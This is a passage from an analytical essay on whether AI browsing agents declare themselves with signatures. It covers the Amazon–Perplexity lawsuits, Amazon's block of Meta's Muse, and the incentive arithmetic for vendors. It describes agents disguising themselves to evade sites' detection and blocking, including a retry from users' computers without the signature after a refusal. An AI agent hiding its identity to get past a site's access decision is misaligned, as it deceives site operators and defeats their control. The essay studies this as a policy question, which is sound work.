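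Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December the trial judge dismissed parts of the complaint but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

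The August ruling depended on where the requests came from, not on whether the agent identified itself. A cloud agent's requests to the shop come from its vendor's servers, so the vendor can't count on the same defence. Vendors of undeclared agents therefore have a legal reason to run them on users' devices, where they are also hardest for sites to recognise.

Before the August ruling, Srinivasan argued in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (2026) that signatures would strengthen sites' legal position. She cites a 2021 Supreme Court decision that makes liability for hacking depend on whether a technical gate was open or closed. A site that required a valid signature would have such a gate, and anyone who forged a signature or avoided the check would have bypassed it. The August ruling makes this argument less useful against vendors, because a court that followed the ruling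 would treat the user as the one accessing the site.

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September, without waiting for the courts, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon told customers that an unauthorised AI agent was violating terms the customers had accepted. It complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that anything a user shares goes into secure storage.

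Amazon recognised and blocked Muse without a signature, so the disguise didn't hide Muse from a company with Amazon's resources. But it isn't clear that signing would have helped. Amazon wants agents to "operate openly" and to accept a site's decision not to admit them, and it has already barred a fetcher that operates openly. Agents would also bypass Amazon's adverts whether they signed or not. Amazon may still soften its position. Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) quotes its chief executive as expecting to "find ways to partner" with outside agents, and Digiday says Amazon is reportedly reconsidering the block on Muse.

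### Why honest vendors might stop declaring

Suppose an undeclared agent completes 80% of its tasks, and each completed task is worth €2 to the user. The user then gains an average of €1.60 per attempt. If the agent signs, altered pages cost the user an average of €0.05 per completed task, so each is worth €1.95. The signed agent has to complete just over 82% of its tasks to do as well.

If refusals by sites mean that signed agents complete only 70% of attempts, the user gets about €1.37 per attempt, a loss of roughly 24 cents. About 20 cents of the loss comes from refusals and less than 4 cents from altered pages. Manipulation would have to be much more common or more costly to matter as much to the vendor as access does. The vendor may not count the loss from altered pages at all, since users complain about failed bookings but rarely find out about a fee the agent never saw.

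Vendors also take risks when they don't declare their agents, which this example leaves out. Perplexity was removed from Cloudflare's list and had to defend a lawsuit, and Muse lost access to Amazon. A large vendor might accept those risks if enough sites let its disguised agents in.

Each vendor's choice whether to sign also affects how sites treat everyone else. Suppose the hotel earns an average of €12 from each visit by a guest's agent and loses €2 on each visit by a hostile bot. If it can't tell them apart, it should block unsigned automation when guests' agents make up less than one in seven unsigned visits, since the gain from one agent offsets the loss from six bots. When most honest agents sign, few of the unsigned visitors are honest, so the hotel blocks them all, which gives the remaining vendors a reason to sign. If enough honest vendors stop signing, the share rises above one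 in seven and the hotel lets unsigned visitors in, leaving vendors even less reason to sign. Either signing or not signing could therefore sustain itself once enough vendors did it.

OpenAI's dots show how a declared agent can become an undeclared one. According to Maynard, OpenAI advises customers whose dot is blocked in the cloud to have it try again from their own computer. A site that blocks the signed visit may then get an unsigned one from the same customer. The site would record a successful block, but the second visit would lack the signature that told it whom to contact.

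Maynard recommends that sites decide which actions to allow an agent, instead of admitting or refusing it entirely. An unsigned agent could browse the catalogue, but the site would ask for verification before a login or a payment. This would reward signing where sites have the most to lose, and it would suit an agent that reads pages undeclared and signs only to buy.

Shops also lose sales by refusing agents. Digiday cites a forecast by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of $357 billion in online sales during the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. "Influence" covers much more than purchases by agents, so the figure is a poor measure of what a shop would lose by blocking them. But a shop that believes the forecast has some reason to let agents in, signed or not.

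### Data that would settle it

In the most useful experiment, researchers would send the same agent to the same sites with its signature switched on or off at random. They could rent a cloud browser, give it ordinary tasks such as finding a room and reaching the payment page, and record refusals, bot tests, charges and completed tasks. With about 300 sites in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 70% and 80%. They would need to repeat the test on users' own computers, because a site may recognise a cloud browser even when its signature is off.

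Such an experiment would need to separate sites that have a deal with the agent's vendor from sites that don't. Otherwise, a good result for ChatGPT agent might be due to OpenAI's contracts, and a smaller vendor might see no change after it starts signing its agent's requests.

Cloudflare and Akamai could use their own records to help show whether signing gets agents better access to websites. Cloudflare already publishes the traffic patterns of each signed agent. If it also published the share of requests that sites refuse or challenge, for both signed agents and agents it recognises without a signature, vendors could compare the two. The comparison would be imperfect because signed agents may attempt riskier tasks or visit different sites.

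Vendors have the most direct evidence of whether agents are giving up on declaring themselves, because they can see how often a user's agent retries without a signature after a site refuses its signed request. If these retries became more common while signed agents' completion rate fell, blocking would be pushing honest agents to hide what they are. A rising share of signed traffic would be encouraging only if it included agents running on users' own devices, since those have the most to lose by declaring themselves and, after the August ruling, the strongest legal position if they don't.
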